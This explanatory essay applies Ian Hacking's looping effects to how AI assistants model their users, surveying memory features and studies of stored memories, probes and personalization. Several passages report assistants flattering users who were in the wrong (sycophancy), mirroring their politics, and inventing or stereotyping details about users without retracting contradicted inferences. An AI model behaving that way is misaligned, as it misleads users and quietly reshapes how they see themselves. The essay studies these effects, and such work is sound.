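# How AI systems' models of their users can change who those users become

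## Looping effects, interactive kinds and labels

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini form a picture of the person using them and fit their answers to it. Whether or not the picture is accurate, it can affect users, who read those answers, often daily, and may come to think or act differently. From the 1980s on, the Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking studied an older form of this process, mostly in psychiatry and medicine. He used the term "looping effect" for the way a classification changes the people it covers and then has to change to keep up with them.

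Suppose a man who has just started a new job asks an AI assistant to check his emails before he sends them, four times in one week. The assistant keeps notes between conversations, and it records that he is anxious and likes reassurance. From then on it opens its answers to him with comfort, breaks simple tasks into small steps, and leaves out risks it would mention to other users. Nobody has told the man that he is anxious, but he notices how gently the assistant treats him, and after some months he starts to describe himself that way. He now asks it to check nearly every email. When the assistant next updates its note, it has much stronger evidence that he is anxious than it had in the first week.

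The case is hypothetical, and it leaves open whether the man was anxious all along. Someone who saw only the end would find an anxious man and an accurate note about him, but could not tell from the note's accuracy alone whether the assistant had detected his anxiety or helped cause it.

The note is part of the assistant's *user model*, which is everything the system represents about this user, whether as stored text, a profile or activity inside the neural network. *Personalization* means adapting the answers to that model. The man's *self-concept* is what he believes about his own traits, abilities and values. A *preference* is a tendency to want or choose one thing over another, such as wanting a second look at every email. Preferences can change without changing the self-concept. For example, he might come to rely on the checking but never think of himself as a worrier.

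### Hacking's account

Most things, such as quarks, behave the same way whatever people call them. In a 1986 essay quoted in Muhammad Ali Khalidi's *Interactive Kinds* (2009), Hacking wrote that doctors attack tuberculosis bacilli because they have classed them as harmful, but that the vaccine kills the bacilli, not the description. People, however, can respond to how they are described. A woman who learns that officials count her as a refugee may begin to act accordingly. By 1999 Hacking was calling categories whose members can react to their own classification "interactive kinds", and categories such as quarks "indifferent kinds".

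In *Kinds of People*, a lecture to the British Academy, Hacking (2007) called the people that researchers study "moving targets" because the research changes them. Doctors, psychologists and sociologists tend to treat the people they study as definite classes with definite properties, which more work will uncover, but they end up describing people slightly different from those they began with.

Multiple personality was the case Hacking knew best. Around 1970, a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it after a handful of sensational cases. More and more unhappy people then showed the symptoms, which were at first the expected ones and later much stranger. Early patients had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was seventeen. This pattern became part of the standard list of symptoms, and therapists began drawing out more personalities as part of the treatment. They also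 settled on a cause, early sexual abuse that the patient had repressed, and patients who knew the theory reported memories that matched it. Hacking had once declared that there could never be bars for "splits" as there were gay bars, but in 1991 he went to one.

The name was only one cause of these changes. Hacking lists five interacting elements, and thinks philosophers, himself included, write too much as if only the word and the people mattered. The classification was multiple personality disorder, and the people were patients who could not cope. The institutions included clinics, a professional society, weekend courses for therapists and the talk shows of Oprah Winfrey and Geraldo Rivera. "Knowledge", in his loose sense, was whatever those institutions taught as fact, true or not, such as the claim that five per cent of the population had the disorder. The experts were the professionals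 who produced that knowledge, vouched for it and used it on patients. Hacking had given the same list a year earlier in *Making Up People*, an essay for the London Review of Books, where he warned that the weight of each element differs from case to case.

One of Hacking's anecdotes shows how much a patient's surroundings matter. When a patient announced that she had multiple personality, a doctor in Ontario would ask for her health insurance card, which had one name and one photograph, and say that this was the person he was treating. Hacking guesses that a patient persuaded by this doctor would become a very different kind of person from one treated by a doctor who believed in multiple personality. Psychiatrists have since renamed the condition dissociative identity disorder. They no longer expect patients to arrive with several separate personalities, and patients have stopped presenting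 that way.

If Hacking's history of schizophrenia is right, the diagnosis twice changed what patients reported, and their reports then changed the diagnosis. The philosopher Jessica Laimann retells this history in *Capricious Kinds* (2018). The doctors who introduced the diagnosis looked for flat emotion and considered hearing voices a minor matter, so patients mentioned their voices freely. About thirty years later, when experts drew up working criteria, they found that everyone with the diagnosis heard voices and made this a major criterion. People later began trying to avoid the diagnosis, so patients stopped reporting voices, and the experts gave the criterion less weight. In *The Looping Effects of Human Kinds* (1995), Hacking described such cycles as "loop upon loop", with no natural end.

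In Hacking's account, a classification can loop even when it is true. He separates the claim that there were no multiple personalities in 1955 from the claim that in 1955 this "was not a way to be a person", meaning that nobody experienced themselves like that or dealt with family, employers and counsellors as such a person. For multiple personality he accepts both claims. For high-functioning autism he thinks it absurd to say that no such people existed in 1950, but he holds that it was not then a way to be a person. Leo Kanner introduced the diagnosis of infantile autism in 1943. Some of the children who received it grew up to speak fluently and get by socially, and they changed what experts and the public understood by autism. Other adults, who had never had a diagnosis, could then recognise themselves in them. Similarly, the man with the emails may have been anxious from the first week,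 and the way the assistant treats him could still change how he understands that anxiety.

### The direct and the indirect route

A label can affect a person directly when she knows what others call her and responds to it. She may grow into the label or fight it, and Hacking's theory does not predict which. Khalidi calls the first sort of kind "self-fulfilling" and the second "self-defeating". Some patients came to identify with multiple personality and took on more of its features. Someone whom the authorities class as a child abuser may reject the label and change his behaviour until it no longer fits. Hacking's favourite example of large-scale resistance is gay liberation, in which the people under study took control of the classification from the experts.

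In the indirect route, other people know the label and act on it, so the person labelled may never hear it. Some of Hacking's own examples depend on this route. Young children and people with severe autism may have no idea how doctors classify them, but their families do, and the families behave differently. Women refugees who speak no English can acquire the characteristics that go with the category because officials and aid workers treat them as members of it. Khalidi quotes Hacking on why most patients with multiple personality were women. One researcher had conjectured that the men ended up in the criminal justice system instead. Hacking supposed that staff in both the medical and criminal justice systems train the people in their charge to fit expectations, and that those people find it easiest to behave as they are supposed to.

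The two routes can have opposite effects. Laimann gives the example of a person who is so troubled by being labelled a criminal that he resolves to keep the law, but who also finds that many jobs are now closed to him, which makes illegal income more tempting. Someone predicting the outcome from the label alone would have to guess which effect was stronger. She draws on other philosophers for a longer list of mechanisms, which variously affect a person's deliberate choices, automatic behaviour and surroundings.

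An assistant often begins on the indirect route, where the user sees its answers but not its note about him, which may be stored in a file or not written down. But people interpret how others treat them. An *implied label* is a description that nobody states but that a person infers from this treatment, as the man did when he noticed how gently the assistant handled him. He was then on the direct route, with a label he had supplied himself. Experiments on labelling can test how readily people make such inferences.

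### Objections to interactive kinds

Hacking's early work also claimed that feedback makes kinds of people fundamentally unlike natural kinds. Natural kinds are groupings, such as gold or tigers, that scientists use in laws and predictions. Rachel Cooper (2004), in *Why Hacking is wrong about human kinds*, answered that feedback also affects plants and animals. Because marijuana is illegal, growers raise it in attics and wardrobes, which changes how the plants look. Breeders have changed the shape of sheep and pigs by breeding from the animals that judges name "Best in Show". Hacking replied that people change because they become aware of how others describe and judge them, while plants have no such awareness.

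Cooper accepts the difference but denies that it matters as much as Hacking needs it to. She points out that only bacteria respond to antibiotics, yet nobody concludes that bacteria are not a natural kind. She doubts that people change faster than viruses mutate, and argues that even if people did change too fast for science to keep up, this would only make human kinds less useful for prediction. She also insists that the changes are real. A woman who slims because of pictures of the ideal figure has lost actual weight, and the patients who started barking after animal personalities appeared on American chat shows really barked. Cooper is happy to learn from the case studies and does not mean her argument as an attack on them.

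Khalidi extends the same argument to dogs. On one account of domestication, people bred the tamer wolves, whose offspring were tamer still, and eventually needed new words for dogs and then for breeds. This completes the loop even though the animals are not self-conscious. Hacking had remarked that this sort of feedback works over many generations and not on individuals. Khalidi replies that trainers shape individual dogs too, and that nobody has explained why slower change should count for less. In his view, awareness mainly speeds up the loop, because people who notice how others are treating them can respond within a lifetime, or much sooner.

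By 2007 Hacking had given up the general claim, because he no longer believed that natural kinds were a definable class from which human kinds could be distinct. He called Cooper's paper astute but thought it had missed the root of the problem. His final position was "Interaction, yes, but interactive kinds as a distinct class, no." This seems the right place to leave the question. "Interactive kind" is still a useful name for any category whose members can respond to being placed in it, either directly or through how others treat them. People can respond in these ways whether or not philosophers find a deep difference between people and dogs. For AI assistants, Khalidi's point about awareness matters most. If a label can affect people who are unaware of it, hiding the user model from the user does not prevent it from having effects.

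Laimann thinks both sides were wrong to treat instability as the problem, because science copes well enough with unstable objects. Microbiologists still understand bacteria, even though a single bacterium can grow within thirty hours into a population in which every base pair of the genome has mutated thirty times. She worries more about feedback that holds a classification in place. Her main example is the old belief that men and women differ by nature in character and ability. People who held it raised children accordingly and arranged schools and jobs to match. The children grew up to fit the belief, and scientists then took the fit as evidence for it. Laimann calls this stabilizing feedback opaque, because a classification that keeps succeeding gives nobody a reason to doubt it. She calls feedback transparent when it leads people to outgrow a category, since experts then notice a problem.

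Laimann argues that a category of people often has two layers. The base is the set of properties that define membership, and the status is the social position that comes with other people's recognition of that membership. The base of unemployment is lacking paid work and being available for it, while the status includes stigma. Laimann cites research by O'Donnell and colleagues (2015), which found evidence that the stigma itself damages health and noted that earlier studies had looked mostly at lack of money, structure and company. Researchers who study only the base will attribute to it effects that the status causes. The same mistake is possible in the email case. "Anxious" describes a trait of the man, but it also makes him someone the assistant soothes and shields. A note that records only his worrying leaves out the soothing, which may be producing some of the worry.

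### From influence to loop

Jonathan Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, argues that Hacking conflates classificatory feedback with looping effects. In classificatory feedback, a classification changes people's experience and behaviour, which Tsou thinks happens almost everywhere. A looping effect also requires many of the people classified to change in the same way, and by enough that the classification's meaning has to change. Tsou thinks this is much rarer. An HIV diagnosis, for example, changes a patient's life, often through stress and stigma, but those changes give doctors no reason to redefine HIV. Depression is an intermediate case. Its core symptoms appear across cultures, but patients in China more typically report headaches and dizziness while Western patients report guilt, so looping may have created subtypes without changing the core symptoms.

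Hacking might answer that he never meant that every classification loops, and Tsou allows that the 1995 essay can be read that way. The distinction is useful either way, and it applies to AI assistants with one adjustment. A change in one patient will not alter a psychiatric category that covers thousands, but a user model covers only one user, so a change in that user may be enough to rewrite it. Whether a private record of one person is a "kind" in Hacking's sense is a further question.

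For an assistant and its user, the process has four steps:

1. Inference: the system forms a user model, or updates one, from what the user writes and does.
2. Treatment: the system's answers to this user differ because of the model.
3. Uptake: the user's self-concept or behaviour changes in response to the label or to the treatment.
4. New evidence: the user's changed words and behaviour reach the system and affect the next version of the model.

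Khalidi's own scheme for multiple personality has five stages and begins earlier, with the invention of the concept. Assistants mostly skip that stage, since words like "anxious" were in use long before assistants existed. His scheme also ends with a change to the shared concept, whereas the fourth step above changes one user's record.

The first three steps are influence in one direction. They become part of a loop only if the change in the person, the third step, alters the system's later model of him, the fourth. If the man comes to see himself as anxious and then closes his account, the assistant has changed him but there is no loop. The same is true if he keeps the account but the system never updates its note. There is also no loop if the note becomes more certain while he stays the same, for example because the system treats its own earlier summary as new evidence.

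"Alter" needs some care because of Laimann's stabilizing feedback. The man's note has contained the word "anxious" since the first week, so on a strict reading of Tsou's definition nothing has looped. But if the man hadn't changed, a few months of ordinary emails might have led the system to weaken the entry or drop it. The later model should therefore be compared with the model the system would have held if the treatment had left him as he was. Since that can't be learned from the note alone, a researcher would need to follow similar users whom the assistant had treated like everybody else and see what it recorded about them.

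## How an assistant builds a model of its user and acts on it

The assistant in the email example kept a note about the man, but it could have treated him as anxious without one. If he had sent all four emails in one conversation, his worried questions would still have been in the language model's input when it wrote its fifth answer. A user model can exist in the current conversation, in stored memory, or in the neural network's activations. Users can read and delete much of what is in the conversation and stored memory, but they have no access to the activations.

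A language model keeps nothing from one answer to the next, so each time the system gives it the conversation so far, in a block of text called the *context window*. Whatever the user has revealed stays available until the conversation ends or outgrows the window. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested how well models retain the age, gender or socioeconomic status that a user states at the start. As the conversation went on, they measured how probable each model rated the different groups the user might belong to. At the end, the user's actual socioeconomic group was still rated the most probable at least 99% of the time. The results were weakest for gender, where the figure fell to 69% for Gemma, an open model from Google.

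An assistant with memory saves text about the user and adds some of it to the context window of a new chat. The network processes all the text in that window afresh, computing intermediate numbers called activations that lead to its answer. Notes and earlier messages can affect the answer only through these activations. Deleting a note may therefore achieve less than the user hopes. If the man removes the word "anxious" from his file and then pastes in another email with a nervous question, the network may still represent him in much the same way because of the email.

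### Memory in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved memories. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a product announcement from June 2026, ChatGPT wrote these during conversations, relying on strong cues such as an instruction to remember a trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that builds a picture of the user from many past chats, including things the user mentioned only in passing. The 2026 version builds memory mainly through this process. It also revises entries over time, so a note about a July trip to Singapore later becomes a note that the user went.

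Depending on the user's plan and region, ChatGPT can now draw on past chats, saved memories, files, connected apps such as Gmail, and custom instructions written by the user. Users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers. OpenAI warns in its current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, that this summary can omit details, including some that are "unsuitable for the summary", and that the sources shown under an answer may not include everything that shaped it. A user could therefore read the whole summary and still not know what her answers depend on. She can also select "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT bring up a subject less often but doesn't delete the original chat or file.

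Claude saves memory as separate topics during a conversation. An older version, which a small number of organisations still have, writes a summary every 24 hours instead. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists what Claude remembers, including the user's job and projects, the people and places in their life, and their "communication preferences and working style". Memory is on by default for individual users, who can open each topic and edit or delete it. Deleting a conversation does not delete the topics saved from it.

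By default, Claude does not store information about sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics, though users can turn this on. It never stores information about some others, such as criminal history and immigration status, even on request. These rules are based on subject, so they may not cover a sensitive label that is worded differently. An entry saying that the man has an anxiety disorder would presumably count as health information, but one saying that he likes a reassuring tone looks like a communication preference and could lead to the same gentle treatment.

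Google's version for Gemini is Personal Intelligence. Google says that for each request, Gemini determines whether the user's instructions, past chats or connected apps could help with the answer. Users choose which apps to connect, including Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, Search, Maps and YouTube. Gemini's model of a user can therefore contain a good deal that the user never typed to Gemini. Google's overview page describes the feature as a beta for most of the world, excluding the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria. Britain did get a simpler memory of past chats, which Google switched on by default (*Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*). To make Gemini forget something from a connected app, a user has to delete the chats that mention it and disconnect the app, since either can supply it again.

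### What ChatGPT saved about 80 people

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked at what ChatGPT had actually saved, whereas company documents describe how memory should work. They analysed the histories of 80 people who had obtained a copy of their ChatGPT data under European data protection law and then donated it. The files of 65 people contained memory entries, 2,050 in all.

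ChatGPT created 96% of the entries without any explicit request that the researchers could detect in the user's preceding message to remember, save or forget something. They searched for trigger words, but the ones they list are English, and 48 of the 80 participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. The search may have missed some requests in other languages, so the true share could be somewhat lower. It would have to have missed a great many for unrequested entries to be a minority.

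Psychological information appeared in 52% of the entries. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label each entry using categories from research on how people understand other minds, such as emotions, beliefs and desires. "Desires" accounted for 73% of the psychological entries, but the category covers any preference or goal, so the 52% includes entries that aren't especially personal. Emotions appeared in 14% of the psychological entries, or roughly 7% of all entries. Some entries were very personal, though. One described a fear of failure over career decisions, and another said the user felt lonely at times despite having friends and family. In a third, ChatGPT recorded that the user relied heavily on its advice because doctors were hard to reach and money was short.

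Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of the memories are directly grounded in what the user had said. They measure grounding as the fraction of a memory's words that also occur in a comparison text. The average is 84% when that text is the user's full history, but 47% when it is only the message that triggered the memory. A long history will contain most common words anyway, so a high overlap is fairly easy to get. The full history also included ChatGPT's own earlier memories, which the researchers suggest may influence later ones. If so, part of the overlap reflects those earlier memories rather than what the user said.

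In their other, more informative test, they asked GPT-4o to judge whether each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some entries were rated too low because the judge could not see files that users had uploaded. Others were guesses. When a user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded "User likes Nirvana", which is probably true, but the user could have been choosing music for somebody else's party.

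So most of these entries matched what people typed, but they weren't necessarily true of them. If someone tells ChatGPT after a bad meeting that he is hopeless at presentations, it may save a note saying so, even if that isn't true.

The participants were also unusual. They came through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in research. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use, and nearly three-quarters were men. The entries come from the saved-memories system, which OpenAI has since largely replaced with dreaming. The new system relies even less on explicit requests, but the old accuracy figures can't be applied to it.

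### Filling in the gaps

In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) invented 150 people and gave 12 language models only three facts about each, typically a job and one or two hobbies. They then asked the models to write a dating profile for the person, plan a weekend, draft a letter of recommendation, choose a $100 birthday present, and describe the person's apartment and biggest source of stress.

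A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the resulting 143,616 claims into four classes: those that restated a given fact, went one common-sense step beyond it, relied on a stereotype, or had no basis. The last two classes together made up between 35% and 49% of each model's claims, with a mean of 41.6%. To check the sorting, a human annotator classified 400 claims without seeing Opus 4.7's labels and agreed with them 95% of the time on whether a claim went too far.

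Pure invention averaged 31.1%, about three times the rate of stereotyping. But the models overreached more with people who fitted a stereotype, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga, than with people who defied one, such as a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting (44.8% versus 37.0%). All 12 models showed this difference.

Some of the tasks almost require invention, so these rates shouldn't be read as error rates for memory. A model has to make up details to describe an apartment it has never heard about, and a letter of recommendation has to credit its subject with something. The apartment task had the highest rate, 57.8%, and the birthday present the lowest, 27.0%, because a model can choose a present from a stated hobby. Sun and colleagues also asked the same models to list what they could infer from the three facts, with evidence, and the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6%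 of those inferences incorrect. The models were fairly careful when they only had to make inferences, but much less careful when they had something to write for the user, which is what assistants do most of the time.

A model could audit its own claims before saving them, but when 12 models audited their own answers, the results varied widely. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, flagged 13.0% of its claims, while the judge flagged 48.7%. Kimi K2.5 flagged 58.2% of its claims, while the judge flagged 43.1%. Models that reported the least overreach tended to commit the most, with a rank correlation of −0.60. That relationship is uncertain because the sample is small, and the confidence interval runs from −0.90 to just above zero. Self-auditing was more useful for comparing answers from the same model, and most models were reasonably good at identifying which of their answers had the most overreach.

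In a smaller pilot, each model kept a profile of the user over eight rounds of simulated conversation and updated it after every round. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125. The five models whose profiles grew fastest removed between 0.4% and 5% of their attributes from one round to the next. No model withdrew an inference because the user later contradicted it. For example, GPT-5.5 recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" in the second round and kept it after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

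In the pilot, Sun and colleagues used only two invented people and told the models to retain earlier attributes, so they warn against reading much into the growth of the profiles. They put more weight on the differences between models given the same instruction. GPT-5.4-nano's profiles hardly grew, because it replaced most of its entries each round. The models with the longest profiles may simply have followed the instruction best. A product whose instructions were to remove old entries might get quite different profiles. OpenAI says that dreaming does revise old entries, though its example is a trip that has ended, not a judgement about someone's character. Slow revision has further effects once the answers start to change the user.

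The gap between this 41.6% and the 9% of ChatGPT memories that GPT-4o rated as weakly supported or unsupported is smaller than it looks. Dash and colleagues examined notes that ChatGPT had saved from real, often long conversations, while Sun and colleagues examined whatever the models wrote when given three facts. An invented detail in a birthday suggestion does little harm if it isn't saved after the chat. But chat histories contain the assistant's words as well as the user's, so a system that builds memory from them needs a way to distinguish its own guesses from what the user said.

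### Traits inside the network

An assistant's memories are in words, but researchers have to look at a network's activations to find out what it represents about a user while it is composing an answer. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Kind of User Are You?* for several open-weight chatbots, whose internals anyone can inspect. Because real conversations with known users were scarce, they had ChatGPT and Llama play users of different ages, genders, education levels and socioeconomic statuses.

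At each layer, the network represents the conversation as a long list of numbers, which one can think of as a point **h** in a space with thousands of dimensions. A *linear probe* is a very simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of those numbers:

$$\text{score} = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h} + b$$

Training adjusts the weights **w** and the constant *b* until the score separates, for example, the conversations of richer users from those of poorer ones. If this works, **w** gives a direction in the space along which the network's state varies with the user's status. Chen and colleagues found such directions for all four traits. Their gender probe, trained only on role-played users, also predicted the self-reported gender of real Reddit commenters with 89.5% accuracy. They dropped an initial non-binary category, partly because being non-binary was confused with sexual orientation in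 the generated conversations.

Finding a direction does not show that the network uses it. To test this, the researchers moved the activations along the direction while the model was answering:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{w}$$

Here α sets the strength of the intervention. The user's request stays the same, so any systematic change in the answer comes from the intervention. Over 120 requests, altering the direction had the same effects on the answers as stating the trait in the prompt. As the researchers raised the represented socioeconomic status step by step, the model suggested increasingly expensive items.

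*How High Is 0.6?*, a re-analysis from October 2026, weakens the probing evidence. It compares the probes that Chen and colleagues published in 2024 for Llama-2-Chat-13B with a classifier that has no access to the network and only counts short runs of words and letters in the conversation. The probe and the classifier both reached an accuracy of 0.98 for age. Their respective accuracies were 0.94 and 0.92 for gender, 0.96 and 0.97 for education, and 0.97 and 0.96 for socioeconomic status. The role-played users' wording revealed these attributes, so a probe could score highly just by detecting the wording. High accuracy on such data therefore can't establish that the network has a user model, though the network may still have one. The Reddit result may have the same weakness, since men and women on Reddit may well write differently.

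The steering results are harder to explain away, because prices rose while the words in the conversation stayed the same, so word counts can't explain the increase. They show that these networks contain something that acts as an adjustable setting for the user's status. It is less clear how much ordinary conversations change this setting, since researchers can choose how strongly to adjust it.

Other recent work suggests that real users' traits are harder to infer than those of role-played users. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), the model Kimi guessed users' demographics from their conversations. For most traits, it did no better than always naming the most common group; the exceptions were gender and English proficiency. Linear probes on two smaller models, from the Gemma and Llama families, generally did beat that baseline, though only in some of the later layers. Because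 the study questioned one model and probed two others, these results don't establish that a model represents more about its users than it can report.

### From the user model to the answer

Users can sometimes see how an assistant's model of them affects its replies. In a language with gendered forms of "you", an assistant has to choose one, which shows the user what it has guessed. OpenAI's announcement of dreaming shows two answers to someone with a few free days in Singapore after a work trip. Without memory, ChatGPT sends the traveller to a hawker centre, a hall of cheap food stalls, on the first evening and suggests the beaches of Sentosa as one option for the third day. With memory, it plans around birds and a night safari, recommends restaurants with reservations "because you dislike cramped solo seating", and advises skipping Sentosa unless the traveller particularly wants a beach.

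Most people would prefer the second answer. It also gives its reasons, so a traveller who doesn't mind crowded food halls can say so. The assistant in the email example softened its tone and left out risks without telling the man, so he had nothing definite to correct.

*Mirroring* is a kind of treatment that users may find especially hard to notice. It takes two forms. In *sycophancy*, the assistant agrees with users or flatters them more than it should. In *perspective mimesis*, it presents a subject from the user's point of view, whether or not it endorses that view. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, calling them agreement sycophancy and perspective sycophancy. For two weeks, 38 students at American universities asked a chatbot whatever they would normally ask one. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT 4.1 Mini, and each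 student sent it 90 queries on average.

To measure sycophancy, the researchers took ten disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe how they behaved and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong in all ten. Five models answered rewritten versions of these questions, and an answer counted as sycophantic only if it did not hint that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers and matched the majority of three human annotators about 81% of the time. Each model answered without any context, with two weeks of a student's conversation, and with a short memory profile that the researchers had extracted from that conversation. The table gives the share of sycophantic answers without context and the change, in percentage points, with each kind of context.

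| Model | No context | Student's conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For three of the five models, a short profile of the user increased sycophancy far more than the full conversations it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalize, and Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. For the two models they could check, sycophancy did not depend significantly on how accurately the model had described the user's personality, so a wrong profile might make an assistant just as agreeable as a right one. Sycophancy also rose when the researchers filled the context with machine-written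 conversations unrelated to the user, by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. Jain told MIT News that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content.

Perspective mimesis did depend on what the model had inferred. The researchers asked GPT 4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 to explain one possible government policy on each of ten topics, such as immigration, healthcare and taxes. Students saw an answer written with their two weeks of context beside one written without it, and rated how close each came to their own politics on a scale from 1 to 4. Context alone made no significant difference to the ratings, with an average change of +0.18 for Claude Sonnet 4 and −0.04 for GPT 4.1 Mini.

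The models had also written a description of each student's political views from the same conversations, and the students graded these for accuracy from −2 to +2, with 0 for a model that declined to guess. GPT 4.1 Mini's description was at least somewhat accurate for 71% of students and Claude Sonnet 4's for 45%. Each extra point of accuracy was associated with a political rating 0.12 points higher for GPT 4.1 Mini and 0.20 points higher for Claude Sonnet 4. A student whose politics the model had described very accurately would thus see answers about a quarter to two-fifths of a point closer to her own views than a student whose politics it had not inferred at all. These shifts are small on a four-point scale, and they may be overestimates, because the same students graded both the descriptions and the answers and the regression doesn't adjust for students who rate everything generously.

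Sycophancy of this sort pushes many users towards thinking they were right, whatever the assistant has inferred about them. Perspective mimesis is more relevant to looping, because the system gives users different answers depending on what it has inferred about them, and this could move someone towards their own profile.

Both results come from 38 students and five models released in 2025. GPT 5.1, the newest model, was the only one that neither the conversations nor the profiles made significantly more sycophantic, so newer assistants may well do better. The companies' own memory features are not available through the interface researchers use, so Jain and colleagues had to build and test a simple version instead. They expect mirroring to grow stronger over a longer period, but they have not tested this.

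Students gave the two political answers different ratings in 48% of pairs. Some of that must be chance, because a chatbot rarely answers the same question twice in the same words. The students could compare the two answers, but a user ordinarily sees only the personalized one unless she thinks to ask for another. Gemini has an option, "Try without personalization", that regenerates the answer without her past chats, instructions or connected apps.

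## How people respond to being labelled

An assistant can treat a man as anxious for months without changing how he sees himself. He may not notice, or he may think the assistant is wrong about him. Uptake, the step at which a person does change, is easier to study with labels simpler than an assistant's. Researchers have studied it in shoppers, schoolchildren, voters and people reading computer-written descriptions of their personality.

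### One advertisement, three explanations

Behavioural targeting in online advertising closely parallels an assistant's implied labels. Advertisers choose what to show each person based on what that person has searched for, read or bought. In *An Audience of One*, Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) ran four experiments to test their suspicion that people who know this read an advertisement as a description of themselves. Someone shown an advertisement for an expensive watch, for example, would infer that somebody had looked at their browsing and decided they had expensive tastes.

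In the first experiment, 188 college students spent ten minutes online, planning a trip and then browsing freely if they had time left. They all then saw the same advertisement for an invented restaurant called Eatery 21, which served "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". The researchers told one group that the advertisement reflected their online activity, told another that it reflected their age and gender, and gave the third no explanation. The students then rated how likely they were to buy a discount coupon for the restaurant. MediaPost's *Self-Perception May Be Stronger Than Relevance When Targeting Ads* reports average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, of 4.18 for the browsing group, 3.39 for the age-and-gender group and 3.56 for the group with no explanation.

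The browsing explanation therefore added about 0.6 of a point, with roughly 60 people in each group if the researchers divided the students evenly. The age-and-gender explanation made no significant difference. According to Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016), students in the browsing group were also more likely to say that the advertisement implied they had sophisticated tastes in food. Nobody had matched the advertisement to anyone's browsing, so no user model existed. The students were responding to their belief that somebody had drawn a conclusion about them.

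The second experiment measured whether people believed what an advertisement implied about them, not just whether they noticed it. It involved 197 people and an advertisement for a luxury watch. Those who thought their browsing had prompted the advertisement rated their own sophistication at 5.15 on average, against 4.36 for those who thought it was untargeted. MediaPost also reports an average of 4.54 for ratings made before the advertisement appeared, so most of the gap seems to come from the first group thinking more highly of themselves.

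The third experiment used a speaker advertised as environmentally friendly. People who believed that the advertisement reflected their behaviour rated their own "green" values higher, and the effect extended beyond the advertised product to donations to an environmental charity. Accounts of the donation result differ. Ohio State University reports that these people were more likely to donate. Morgan's *Behind the label* refers to the amount they wanted to donate, and the researchers' article for The Conversation says only that they were more interested in donating. If the experiment measured stated intentions, the result is weaker evidence of changed behaviour than actual donations would have been.

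Oetting's *How Targeted Ads Change the Way We Think About Ourselves* describes the fourth experiment, in which the advertisement presented hot chocolate as either an outdoor or an indoor drink. The label "outdoorsy" had no effect on people with no interest in outdoor activities. But an advertisement that correctly identified them as disliking the outdoors could make them feel even less outdoorsy.

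The effect occurred only when people believed that the targeting reflected their own behaviour and found the label plausible. Summers and colleagues also describe the second condition as accuracy, but a label can be plausible without being true. A student might accept the label "sophisticated" just because he once searched for a good restaurant for his parents' anniversary.

The results have other possible explanations. Marsden, a consumer psychologist, argues in *Transparent Behavioural Targeting Boosts Ad Effectiveness by 17%* that telling people an advertisement was based on their browsing may simply have reminded them of things they had done and brought related wishes to mind, without changing how they saw themselves. The higher self-ratings in the watch experiment count somewhat against this, though a reminder could also raise those for a few minutes. Some participants may also have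 guessed what the researchers were looking for. In a large field experiment with real advertisements for a mobile app, Tsekouras, Frick and Li found that telling people about the targeting made the advertisements less effective, and suspected that the disclosure raised privacy concerns. They measured responses to the advertising, not self-concept, so both findings could be right, since a person might feel more sophisticated and still resent the advertiser for looking at their browsing.

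### Why a profile can feel true

KnowMe, a research program, wrote people a paragraph about their personality and values based on their Facebook or Twitter posts. In *Can an algorithm know the "real you"?*, Warshaw, Matthews and colleagues (2015) showed volunteers their profiles and interviewed them. The 18 volunteers all came from one business in the San Francisco Bay Area, and all but one agreed that the program had captured their personality, according to Good Times' *You Are What You Post*. Many found the profile "creepily accurate". They could edit the text but felt unqualified to change much because they trusted the "expert" algorithm.

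*Dice in the Black Box* (Springer, Hollis and Whittaker, 2018) reports that users hesitated to correct a system's profile of their personality even when they disagreed with it or found it unflattering. One user said, "At the end of the day, that's who the system says I am." This hesitation is odd, since people ought to be the experts on their own personalities.

KnowMe may have been accurate, or its users may have been ready to agree with almost anything. To try to separate these possibilities, Springer and colleagues asked people to write about three emotional events from the past three days while a gauge, the "E-meter", supposedly measured how positive or negative their writing was. The gauge actually moved at random with each word of more than four letters, with a slight drift in one direction. The median user rated its accuracy 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate".

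Some users tested the gauge by typing happy or sad words and still believed in it afterwards. One explained a poor reading by saying "I did not give it enough to work with." Others seemed to think it had detected their real feelings despite the words they typed. The study was a pilot with only 12 people, four of whom mainly helped the researchers fix the design, so the rating itself is weak evidence. The users' excuses are more informative because they show how a person can explain away evidence that a system is wrong.

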